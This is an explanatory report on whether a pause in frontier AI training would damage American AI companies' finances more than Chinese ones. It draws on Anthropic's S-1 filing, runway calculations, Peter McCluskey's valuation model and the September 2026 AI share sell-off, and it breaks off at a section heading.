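# Would an AI pause hurt the finances of American AI more than Chinese AI?

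## What would a pause stop, and why might it hurt the United States more?

An AI pause is a temporary halt, agreed or legally required, to training AI models more powerful than a set limit. Most people who propose one want time to learn how to control such models before anyone builds them. The idea became widely known in 2023, when more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists asked AI companies to stop for at least six months. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders cites that appeal in support of its own proposals in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. The companies did not stop, but by 2026 the heads of several of them were talking about slowing down, and President Donald Trump was objecting that the United States would lose ground to China.

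A financial version of that objection applies even if China stops too. American AI companies depend on investors who expect fast progress, while Chinese companies get some of their money from the state. An equal halt in both countries might therefore do more damage in the United States, and China might have the healthier industry when training resumed.

### What a limit on training leaves running

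Training creates or improves a model. Inference is running the finished model for users, and it brings in most of an AI company's revenue. Both need compute, which *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defines as the processing power required to train or run AI models, typically measured in floating-point operations (the single arithmetic steps a chip performs). The total compute used in training largely determines what a big model can do, so many pause proposals forbid any training run above a fixed number of operations.

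Companies could keep selling existing models under such a limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a binding agreement between states that would cap training compute and explicitly allow people to keep using current AI. Inspectors with physical access to the chips would first check whether they were running old models or training new ones. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers this kind of regime and explains that it can spare inference because present systems are not catastrophically dangerous. If someone had already built a catastrophically dangerous model, inspectors would also have to monitor inference, even on quite small clusters of chips.

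During a pause on training new models, OpenAI could still sell ChatGPT subscriptions and Anthropic could still sell Claude to programmers, but each would lose its next model. Each would also save the cost of the training runs it could no longer make, though not necessarily the cost of chips and data centres it had already agreed to pay for. Sales might even keep growing. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic argued that today's models had only begun to spread through the economy, and that it would expect major changes even if capabilities froze where they were. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time and had a strong incentive to think well of its existing products, but the point about early adoption does not depend on its good faith.

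A real agreement could restrict more than big training runs. The regime in *The Closing Window* also restricts research that would raise general-purpose AI capabilities, so a lab could not set its scientists to work on better methods for the restart. The cap on training might also become stricter. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), much of the danger is likely to come from inference or from post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant, and better algorithms will probably make dangerous training possible with less and less compute. A government that acted on this would lower the cap over time or extend it to post-training, and companies would then struggle to improve even the products they could still sell.

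### Four cases that "pause" can mean

The word covers situations with quite different financial effects, and the proposals of 2026 do not all belong to the same one.

The financial argument is hardest to make when a pause binds both countries, because the obvious explanation for American decline, that Chinese labs kept training, no longer applies. Anthropic came close to proposing such a pause in *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. They reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its own software, and warned that AI systems might come to design and build their successors without human help, which is known as recursive self-improvement. They said Anthropic would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several well-resourced frontier labs (the companies that train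 the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or the Chinese firm DeepSeek) in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on each other. Somebody would also have to settle what triggers the pause, what ends it and who adjudicates. None of these arrangements exist yet, and Favaro and Clark thought training is far easier to hide than missile silos.

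The timing of the proposal attracted suspicion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), an analysis from Shanghai, notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing three days earlier, a week after raising $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. In its reading, evidence of danger is also evidence of technical leadership, which companies want investors to see. If so, Anthropic's management presumably did not expect the proposal to frighten those investors away. Management may have judged either that a pause would leave the company's value largely intact or that the conditions for one would never be met, and the proposal would look the same in both cases.

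In a one-sided pause, American labs stop and Chinese labs continue. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on September 23, 2026, would begin with such a pause. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Individuals who broke the law could face 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty". The bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements, but the domestic pause would not wait for them. Casar acknowledged that some people in the tech industry objected to the United States acting first, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*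 (2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the industry, objected too. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he wrote that he could accept a temporary pause, perhaps one lasting several years, but not a permanent ban by one country alone.

The bill might also stop more than training. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of six "precursor" traits, the first of which is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. The sponsors have said that today's models can automate such research, although Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems. Read literally, the bill would take away the revenue from a lab's best existing models as well as its prospects, and the ban on funding would apply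 directly to its investors. Reason is a libertarian magazine and hostile to the bill, and a regulator might read the clause more narrowly. Still, a company facing this law would be in far worse financial shape than one facing a compute cap. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported for the Associated Press that the bill faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress.

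Even a country that pauses alone would not necessarily lose its lead at once. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by learning what the leader has already worked out. As the gap closes, the follower has less left to learn from the leader, so it slows down, and a paused leader stays ahead for longer than the size of its lead would suggest.

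A slowdown is milder than either kind of pause, because training goes on. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for one in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed that companies first give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally governments would seek coordination with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting evaluators. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but asked for legislation that would include speed limits. In December he allowed that a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major countries joined,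 but doubted that such an agreement would last, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers*. Any movement in AI share prices after the September essay is therefore evidence about slower progress, and only indirectly about a halt.

The last case is a market crash without a pause. Investors lose faith in AI companies and money becomes scarce, but the law still lets anyone train whatever they can afford. An American or Chinese company with cash can use the crash to pull ahead, which a binding pause would forbid. A crash also has no set date or condition for ending.

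### The argument in five steps

The argument that a pause would hurt the finances of American AI more than Chinese AI has four premises and a conclusion, and each depends on checkable facts.

1. Investors price American AI companies on progress that has not happened yet. This depends on who pays for American AI and what they think they are buying: the next model, or the income from existing ones.
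2. A pause removes that progress, and with it much of the companies' value. How far valuations would fall depends on how much of the price rests on future models, and on whether investors treat the progress as lost or as late.
3. Investors and lenders then leave, and labs shrink or merge. Here a fall in price has to become a shortage of cash. That depends on whether the people who supply the money can and would withdraw it, and on which labs could survive if they did. Anthropic and OpenAI are stand-alone labs, with no large older business to pay their costs; Google's lab has an advertising business behind it.
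4. Chinese state funds keep paying for researchers, chips and data centres. It has to be true both that the state pays for a large share of Chinese AI and that officials would keep paying through months or years in which the labs could not train anything new.
5. China therefore restarts stronger. That depends on who would have the better models, staff and computing capacity when training resumed.

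The premises do not fully support the conclusion. American labs could lose more money than Chinese ones and still come out ahead, if they entered the pause with a large enough lead. Some people also dispute the third premise and expect the reverse. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, republished from The Conversation, argues that a pause would let overstretched frontier labs recover what they have spent and put profits before progress. It also argues that costly safety standards and limits on chip exports could keep smaller competitors, especially Chinese ones, from catching up. The article offers no financial accounts to support this, and a pause might still be expensive for a lab with high fixed costs, but it identifies a real saving that the five steps leave out.

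### The closest published version

The closest published version of the whole argument is *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance*, a short comment from December 2025 by Chatham House, the London foreign-affairs institute, though it concerns a bursting bubble rather than a pause. According to the comment, large language models were reaching a "performance plateau", with each increase in training cost bringing a smaller improvement, and the companies selling them had no clear route to profit. If the plateau lasted, it would undercut the belief in exponential progress that justified some of the investment, and investors might lose faith.

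In what Chatham House called "only one hypothetical future", American companies would then face severe financial pressure. They might cut skilled staff, raise prices and turn from consumers to defence and national security contracts, where government money is dependable. China would be better protected, though "not watertight from shocks", because its funding mixes state investment, subsidies and private capital, and its developers had favoured smaller, cheaper open-source models, which anyone can download and run. As American firms retreated to premium customers, Chinese firms could use low prices to win over developing countries and neglected sectors, much as they had in solar power and electric vehicles. Chinese systems would become the standard across much of the world.

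AI progress did not plateau. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that the length of task AI models could reliably complete was doubling roughly every four months, down from seven, and that it had seen no slowdown. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, put Anthropic's pace of improvement on well-specified tasks at roughly double what it had been from March 2024 to October 2025. Reason cites this finding as background to the push for a ban. Stalled progress is no longer a reason to expect a crash in 2027, but one could still happen because of the other weakness Chatham House named, the unclear route to profit.

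The comment is relevant because a pause could bring the plateau back by law. But when a technology stalls, investors conclude that further spending is wasted. In a pause, they would have good reason to think that the next model would work and that governments were holding it back temporarily. That would give them a reason to keep their investments if they expected the pause to end. A pause would also require Chinese labs to stop training, which a crash would not.

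The Chinese advantage that Chatham House describes comes from selling cheap models to customers whom American companies have priced out or abandoned, and has little to do with state funds keeping idle research teams together. Serving those customers takes inference, which a cap on training would not restrict, so Chinese companies could keep selling to them throughout a pause even if the state money ran short.

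## Who pays for American AI, and what are they paying for?

American AI labs get their money from customers, who pay to use existing models, and from investors, who are largely funding future ones. The labs pay much of this money to companies that own data centres, and those companies buy chips. The financial effect of a pause therefore depends on how much of the money comes from customers and how much from investors, and on which bills the labs would still have to pay during the pause.

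The best evidence comes from Anthropic's Form S-1, the document in which an American company describes its accounts, contracts and risks before selling shares to the public. Anthropic published it on October 26, 2026, and amended it with newer figures on November 2 and November 10.

### From customers to chipmakers

The main American labs are funded in quite different ways. Anthropic and OpenAI are stand-alone labs that rely on customers and outside investors. Anthropic's funding round in late May made it the more valuable of the two, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI also plans to list its shares, but probably not before 2027, according to the newsletter *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Its author used to work at Goldman Sachs, which led Anthropic's share sale. Until OpenAI publishes a prospectus, outsiders cannot compare its cash with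 its computing contracts, as they now can for Anthropic.

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, and Meta builds its own models, so both can draw on the profits of large advertising businesses, but those profits do not cover everything. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted that Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out. xAI, which makes the Grok models, belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX. SpaceX listed its shares in June, and in October it reported its first profit as a public company, which Parekh attributes to its AI business. Part of that business is renting chips to Anthropic, so Anthropic's customers and investors are helping to pay for xAI.

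Hyperscalers and neoclouds are the next link in the chain. Hyperscalers are very large cloud computing companies such as Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, and neoclouds are newer companies such as CoreWeave that borrow to buy AI chips and rent them out. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud division had a backlog of about $578 billion on September 30, and that Anthropic accounted for about 19% of it. A backlog is money that customers have promised to pay, and the cloud company has to build and deliver the capacity before it receives that money. Some hyperscalers also rent from other companies. Amazon had signed about $165 billion of leases that had not yet started, and Microsoft told investors in October that some of the chips it rents were arriving late.

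Chipmakers come last, and debt matters most at this end. Anthropic has agreed to about $161 billion of five-year leases on systems built around Google's AI chips, TPUs, and supplied through Broadcom. *Anthropic's S-1* (Augment, June 2026) reports that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging about $36 billion of debt for a company created solely to buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. Lenders would pay for the chips upfront and be repaid from Anthropic's rent, so the lab's lease obligations would support loans it never took out. Broadcom would protect the safest classes of debt against the chips losing more value than expected. Augment could not confirm that the deal had closed.

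### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Some AI suppliers also invest in their own customers, which then spend money with them. This is called circular financing. The supplier gains sales and a stake in the customer's growth. Critics worry that these sales look like independent demand even though the seller has partly paid for them, and that if the customer failed, the supplier would lose on both the contract and the shares.

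Anthropic has several such relationships, which *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) traces through the filing. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under an agreement signed in March and offered up to $20 billion more. Amazon bought about $5 billion under an April agreement and offered up to $15 billion more. Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic and provides a line of financing for the rent. Microsoft sells Anthropic computing capacity, owns some of its shares and buys its models.

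Anthropic, however, must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon. Even if it drew every dollar on offer, this year's agreements would cover about a quarter of its minimum payments to Google and less than a fifth of those to Amazon, so most of the money has to come from elsewhere.

A pause could also cut off the money Anthropic has not yet drawn. Amazon releases its extra financing in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches agreed levels of computing capacity. Google's depends partly on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months, and Google can defer payment if Anthropic misses the targets. Anthropic has beaten them so far, but if a pause slowed its sales, it might miss them when it most wanted the money.

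### Anthropic's customers now pay its running costs

Anthropic's revenue was $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion. Computing costs grew much more slowly than revenue for most of that time. Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue in early 2025, and 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026.

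In the third quarter, computing costs rose to $9.86 billion, or 58 cents per dollar of revenue, and an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million. Anthropic blamed $5 billion of computing capacity rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead, and $2 billion of charges for matching employees' charitable donations, which took no cash out of the business. Excluding the donation charges and the pay that employees receive in shares, Anthropic made a profit of 15% of revenue (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

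The much larger losses in the headlines include $80.7 billion for the first half, most of which was an accounting entry. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and as the shares became more valuable, accounting rules required it to record the increase as a loss. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash over the same six months.

Most of the investors' money is therefore still unspent. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. It "has spent very little money", as Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, but $110.8 billion of the total had arrived in the previous six months, so it had had little time to spend it. In November, investors bought another $81.3 billion of its shares, at a valuation near $1.5 trillion. Existing shareholders may have received some of that money, because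 Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) provides for them to sell some of their own shares.

In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the new investors are buying into a business plan centered on recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. A binding pause would stop both Anthropic and its rivals from pursuing that plan.

### How much of the spending is training?

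Anthropic does not publish a figure for training alone, but its accounts limit what that figure could be. Computing and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Serving customers cost $2.4 billion, according to Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). Even if all of that $2.4 billion went on computing, about $6.5 billion of the computing bill was spent on other things. That is 73% of the computing bill and about 38% of all operating costs.

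Kahn's higher figure, $9.7 billion, is probably the full research and development budget, including researchers' pay. Kahn describes it as the cost of computing used to research and develop future models, but it cannot be, because it exceeds the whole computing bill.

Training is only part of the $6.5 billion. The rest includes smaller experiments and Anthropic's own use of Claude, which has grown very quickly. Neely (2026), in *AI spend behaves like payroll (Anthropic)*, cites a line in the filing that values this use at the prices customers pay. In April the monthly value overtook Anthropic's monthly personnel costs, excluding pay in shares. Anthropic's real cost was lower because it does not charge itself those prices. A cap on training would not restrict this use of Claude. The cap would free up at most about three quarters of Anthropic's computing, and probably a good deal less.

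Freeing up computing saves money only if Anthropic can stop paying for it. In the third quarter, about half of its computing bill was for short-term capacity, which it could let lapse fairly soon, but its long-term contracts are much harder to end.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's commitments grew with each version of the filing, from roughly $800 billion in reports of the October original to $900.9 billion on November 10. Nearly all of the money is for computing and infrastructure. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Almost all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports a further $150 billion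 to $175 billion of estimated payments outside the total.

The cancellation terms differ a great deal between suppliers:

| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and does not put it right |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and does not put it right |
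| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | June 2033 | For a serious breach, or for capacity Microsoft has not delivered |
| SpaceXAI, the AI business of SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |

Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity. A pause would probably not change that, because a law against large training runs would not make it illegal to rent chips or impossible to supply them. Anthropic would be paying for capacity it had ordered partly for training but could use only for other work. The SpaceXAI contracts are the important exception, because Anthropic could be out of them by the middle of 2027. They will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026.

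About 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from businesses that pay according to use, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future services, less than two months of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic has been moving large customers to multi-year contracts with fixed minimums by offering them lower prices.

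Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans its capacity around a low-growth scenario, near the tenth percentile of what it expects, so that it can still pay if demand disappoints. But according to the filing, "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash for these commitments. Anthropic's revenue has multiplied every year, so even its low-growth scenario may include a lot of growth.

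### How long Anthropic's money would last

A company's runway is how long it can pay its costs from its cash and income without raising new money. The estimate below is a rough calculation from the published figures and rests on these assumptions:

- **Start date.** The pause begins on October 1, 2026, so that the cash balance and the payment schedule line up.
- **Cash.** Anthropic starts with $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments. It draws no credit and earns no interest.
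- **Revenue.** Without a pause-related fall, revenue stays at the third-quarter rate of $67.8 billion a year.
- **Payroll and other costs.** Everything except computing costs $18.2 billion a year in cash. This comes from the third-quarter accounts, after removing computing, pay in shares and the donation charges. Anthropic's payroll must be smaller, since the figure also covers items such as marketing and offices.
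- **Computing.** Anthropic pays $70.7 billion in the first year. It then pays the rest of the amount due by the end of 2030 in equal instalments, or about $117 billion a year. It cancels nothing and buys nothing extra.

Anthropic could afford to keep its research team together through any pause of ordinary length. If it had no revenue and no computing bills, its cash would cover payroll and all its other costs for more than seven years.

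Computing contracts are the binding cost. They come to almost four times all other costs in the first year and more than six times in later years. Once they are included, the money runs out much sooner:

| Revenue during the pause | Runway without the November share sale | Runway with all $81.3 billion from the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at the third-quarter rate | 2 years 8 months | 3 years 10 months |
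| Falls by half immediately | 1 year 9 months | 2 years 7 months |
| Stops completely | 1 year 4 months | 1 year 11 months |

Anthropic could therefore get through a one-year pause even without revenue, and a two-year pause if revenue stopped growing. To get through a longer one, it would need revenue growth, new funding or better terms. From the second year, it would need about $135 billion of revenue a year to break even, twice its third-quarter rate. Without a pause, it could reach that level quickly, since revenue grew 47% in the third quarter. A pause would make this harder because its models could not improve, although it would have plenty of spare capacity to serve new customers.

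Assuming even instalments probably makes the picture too bleak, because payments are likely to rise over time and late deliveries would postpone some of them. Cancelling the SpaceXAI contracts could matter more. If the schedule counts them for their full term, cancelling would save about $37 billion a year, more than half of the yearly shortfall when revenue is flat. Google and Amazon might also let Anthropic pay later, since their shares in it would lose much of their value if it went bankrupt. The $14.8 billion of undrawn credit would add less than three months of funding in the flat-revenue case.

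Revenue is the hardest assumption to judge. A pause that bound every lab would remove one common reason for customers to leave, because no competitor could release a better model. But it would also give competitors time to catch up with the models already on sale, and labs with similar products tend to compete on price. Price competition had already begun without a pause. Price cuts on new models and negotiated discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters. Because Anthropic's supplier contracts are rigid and its customers can leave easily, a price war would shorten its runway much faster than its wage bill could.

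## How far would American AI valuations fall?

In November 2026 investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, when its revenue was running at $67.8 billion a year. Most of that valuation depends on revenue Anthropic has not yet earned. A two-year pause could cut the company's value by between a sixth and three quarters, depending on whether investors thought the pause had delayed its growth or ended it.

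### Why expected growth makes up most of the price

A share gives its owner a claim on the cash a company will earn in future. Investors count later cash for less than earlier cash, because they could have earned a return on their money while they waited. An investor who wants 10% a year will pay $100 today for $110 next year. The discounted cash flow formula applies this to every future year and adds up the results:

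V = C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + C₃/(1 + r)³ + …

V is the company's value today, C₁ is the cash it earns for its owners in the first year, C₂ is the cash in the second year, and so on. r is the yearly return that investors want. If the cash grows at a steady rate g that is lower than r, the sum simplifies to V = C₁/(r − g).

Small changes in expected growth have large effects on a company's value. When r is 10%, a company whose cash grows by 3% a year is worth about 14 times next year's cash, and one whose cash grows by 7% is worth about 33 times. Investors who lowered their forecast from 7% to 3% would cut the price by 57%, even if next year's earnings stayed the same.

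Anthropic's price is about 22 times its yearly revenue, and a slow-growing software company would sell for a much lower multiple. In mid-September, large American companies traded at just under 19 times their expected yearly earnings, according to The Straits Times' *Nasdaq notches record-high close, AI optimism reignites and US Treasury yields retreat* (2026). If a mature software company keeps 30 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit, 19 times earnings is 5.7 times revenue. To be worth $1.5 trillion at 5.7 times revenue, Anthropic would need about $263 billion of yearly revenue, almost four times what it has. It would reach that level in less than a year if it kept growing as fast as it did in the third quarter.

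The table shows what Anthropic would be worth under three expectations. It assumes that investors want a 10% annual return and ignores any profit made during the two-year pause.

| What investors expect | Value today | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All future profits arrive two years late | $1.24 trillion | −17% |
| Revenue doubles in two years on existing models, then grows slowly | $639 billion | −57% |
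| Revenue grows slowly from now on | $387 billion | −74% |

The 17% figure is too optimistic because it leaves out the computing contracts Anthropic would have to pay for during the delay. The other two figures leave out the company's cash, which was well over $100 billion. They also depend on the profit margin, which was 15% in the third quarter, before charitable donations and pay in shares. If the margin stayed at 15%, a slow-growing Anthropic would be worth only about $193 billion, though any savings on training would raise the margin.

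### McCluskey's model of a two-year pause

Peter McCluskey, an investor, made a much more detailed estimate to find out what a pause would do to his own shares. He published it in May 2026 as *Financial costs of an AI pause* on his blog, Bayesian Investor.

In his scenario, governments decide in late 2027 that AI is slightly more dangerous than nuclear weapons. For two years from the start of 2028, an international agency enforces drastic limits on data centres above a threshold set at roughly the level of the best AI released in 2026. Spending on training falls by 90%. Some of the idle computing goes to inference, because it becomes cheaper. AI capabilities advance at a fifth of the speed they otherwise would have, and other high-performance computing slows by 15%. During 2028 investors expect training to resume in 2030, but have little confidence that governments will allow it at full speed.

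McCluskey's central estimates are:

| Group | Value before the pause | Immediate change | Change after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | $3 trillion | −68.9% | −63.9% |
| Chipmakers | $8 trillion | −56.2% | −49.5% |
| Companies that sell AI applications | $4 trillion | −43.6% | −34.1% |
| Hyperscalers, including Meta and Oracle | $22 trillion | −34.1% | −23.8% |
| Other companies in the S&P 500 | $35 trillion | −12.0% | −0.6% |
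| Whole S&P 500 | $72 trillion | −27.8% | −17.6% |

The S&P 500 is an index of about 500 large American companies. McCluskey expects prices to partly recover within a year because he assumes that investors overreact at first. Some sell out of fear, and others bought shares with borrowed money and have to sell when their brokers demand more cash.

Lower interest rates would also limit the fall. McCluskey expects rates of about 11% in 2029 without a pause and 7% with one, since AI companies would no longer be competing so hard for capital. In the valuation formula, a lower r makes every company's future cash worth more today. That helps explain why companies outside AI lose 12% at first and less than 1% after a year. The labs would lose far more from slower growth than they would gain from lower rates.

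A fall of 68.9% would reduce Anthropic's valuation from $1.5 trillion to about $467 billion, or seven times its current revenue. That multiple is close to a slow-growing software company's, which means McCluskey's investors treat most of a lab's growth as lost.

### Why the length of the pause hardly matters

McCluskey reran the model, changing one assumption at a time. He reports the immediate falls for the S&P 500 and the hyperscalers, but not for the labs.

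| Assumption | Range he tried | S&P 500 | Hyperscalers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much room for easy progress remains | Low to high | −27.1% to −28.4% | −33.2% to −34.9% |
| Length of the pause | 1 to 4 years | −27.5% to −29.6% | −33.7% to −36.7% |
| Speed of progress after the pause | 75% to 30% of the unregulated speed | −24.5% to −30.3% | −29.5% to −37.7% |
| Growth in available computing | 40% to 80% a year | −24.1% to −30.8% | −29.0% to −38.4% |
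| Dependence on training | 0.25 to 0.8 | −22.2% to −31.2% | −26.3% to −38.9% |
| Importance of AI to economic growth | 0.4 to 0.95 | −22.5% to −31.8% | −26.8% to −40.4% |

Dependence on training is the share of AI's near-term economic value that requires new frontier training runs. If companies can get most of that value by selling and refining the models they already have, the pause takes away less of it.

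The model's revenue forecasts explain why a four-year pause does little more damage than a one-year pause. AI revenue falls by 2% in 2028, the first year of the pause, instead of growing by 63%. In 2029, with the pause still in force, it grows by 33%, presumably because cheaper computing attracts more users. After the pause, it grows by 38% in 2030, then slows gradually. An extra year of pause therefore only lowers that year's growth from roughly 37% to roughly 33%. The damage comes mainly from the initial shock, which any pause would bring, and from growth not returning to the 50% to 60% that McCluskey expects without a pause.

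Of the roughly $543 trillion in undiscounted revenue lost through 2040, less than $2 trillion would be lost during the pause itself, in 2028 and 2029. If growth returned to its unregulated rate in 2030, AI revenue in 2040 would be about $100 trillion, half of the no-pause forecast. McCluskey instead assumes regulation that halves the speed of progress, which would leave 2040 revenue at $26 trillion.

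The length of a pause would matter a great deal if investors believed that development would return to full speed afterward. At a 10% discount rate, delaying all of a company's profits by one year lowers its value by 9%, and delaying them by four years lowers it by 32%. An agreement with credible conditions for returning to full speed could therefore limit the financial damage more than one that was simply short.

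### Which assumptions are doubtful?

McCluskey's boldest assumption is that without a pause, economic growth would rise to 30% a year by 2040. AI revenue would then be about $200 trillion, well above what the world economy produces today. He is guessing what investors will believe in 2028, after AI's power surprises them in 2027, and he thinks actual growth could be even higher. The percentage falls he estimates are therefore measured from prices that shares have not yet reached. If a pause began before investors expected 30% growth, they would have less to lose.

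None of his published variations changes the growth assumption. In the mildest combination he reports, AI is less important to the economy and less dependent on training, and the S&P 500 still falls by 18.9%. In the harshest combination of those two assumptions, it falls by 35.9%.

He also assumes that share prices before the pause are reasonable. If they were a bubble, a pause might burst it, and prices would fall further and recover less. Investors would probably see a pause coming, so prices would start to fall while governments were still negotiating, and the drop on announcement day would be smaller than the total fall.

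The model's summary gives an "implied" loss of $839 trillion in the AI sector's market value, alongside a loss of $20 trillion for the whole S&P 500. The first figure must be wrong, because the AI companies in the model are worth only $37 trillion before the pause. McCluskey's program seems to have taken $112 trillion, its estimate of the present value of lost AI revenue, and multiplied it by a price-to-sales ratio of 7.5. Such a ratio applies to a single year's revenue, but the $112 trillion covers thirteen years, so the multiplication counts future revenue many times over.

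The $20 trillion figure is more sensible. AI companies account for $15.8 trillion of it, which is what they would lose if about 14% of the $112 trillion in revenue were profit.

McCluskey told a reader that about a third of his wealth was in Micron, which makes memory chips, and that he was selling some of his AI shares each week because of the risk. He also funds groups preparing for a pause, and expects to support one when it becomes politically possible.

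The model contains no Chinese companies, which is its main limitation for a comparison with China. The sell-off of September 2026 offers some evidence on both countries, because investors in both received bad news about the pace of AI on the same day.

### The sell-off of September 14

Amodei published his call for a slowdown on Saturday, September 12, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon agreed with him. On Monday, investors sold AI shares around the world. Optimism about AI had been the main cause of the past year's rise in share prices, according to AFP's *Slow the AI race?* (2026).

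| Company | Business | Change on September 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia (US) | AI chips | −3.4% |
| Micron (US) | Memory chips | −5.3% |
| SK Hynix (South Korea) | Memory chips | −6.3% |
| CXMT (China) | Memory chips | −4.0% |
| ASML (Netherlands) | Machines for making chips | −7.3% |
| SoftBank (Japan) | Investor in OpenAI | About −10% |
| Zhipu (China, listed in Hong Kong) | Frontier lab | −9.1% |
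| MiniMax (China, listed in Hong Kong) | Frontier lab | −6.5% |
| Alphabet (US) | Hyperscaler and frontier lab | Almost +2% in the morning |
| Microsoft (US) | Hyperscaler | +1.6% in the morning |

The figures for Nvidia, Micron and ASML come from Zheng's report for the Chinese business news service Yicai, *“AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元* (2026). Those for the other chipmakers and the two Chinese labs come from Caixin's *全球芯片、AI股齐跌 Anthropic、OpenAI等呼吁放缓AI引发恐慌* (2026), and SoftBank's comes from ifeng's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026). Nvidia lost $177 billion of market value, but the Nasdaq, an American index with many technology companies, fell only 0.6%.

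Other news was pushing prices down. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, points out that oil had risen above $108 a barrel, the interest rate on ten-year US government bonds had touched 5%, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates that week. Higher rates increase r in the valuation formula, which lowers valuations most for companies whose profits lie far in the future. Nvidia's shares had already fallen about 5% in the four trading days before Amodei's essay.

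Two of the largest falls had separate causes. On the day before the sell-off, Zhipu announced that it would raise about HK$39.3 billion ($5 billion), its second fundraising since July. New shares dilute existing ones, and companies usually sell them at a discount, so the announcement would probably have lowered Zhipu's share price even without the slowdown news. MiniMax's 6.5% fall is the better guide to how investors in Chinese labs reacted to that news.

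In SoftBank's case, Altman had just said that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026, partly because of safety concerns (ifeng, *亚洲AI和芯片股周一集体下跌 软银一度暴跌13.2%*, 2026). That postponed when SoftBank could easily sell its stake. SoftBank had also borrowed $11.87 billion more to invest in OpenAI (Stanciuc, *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI*, 2026). Its shares had risen by 22% in the previous week (*SoftBank-Aktie -14%*, 2026), so some investors may have been taking profits.

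### Why some hyperscalers rose

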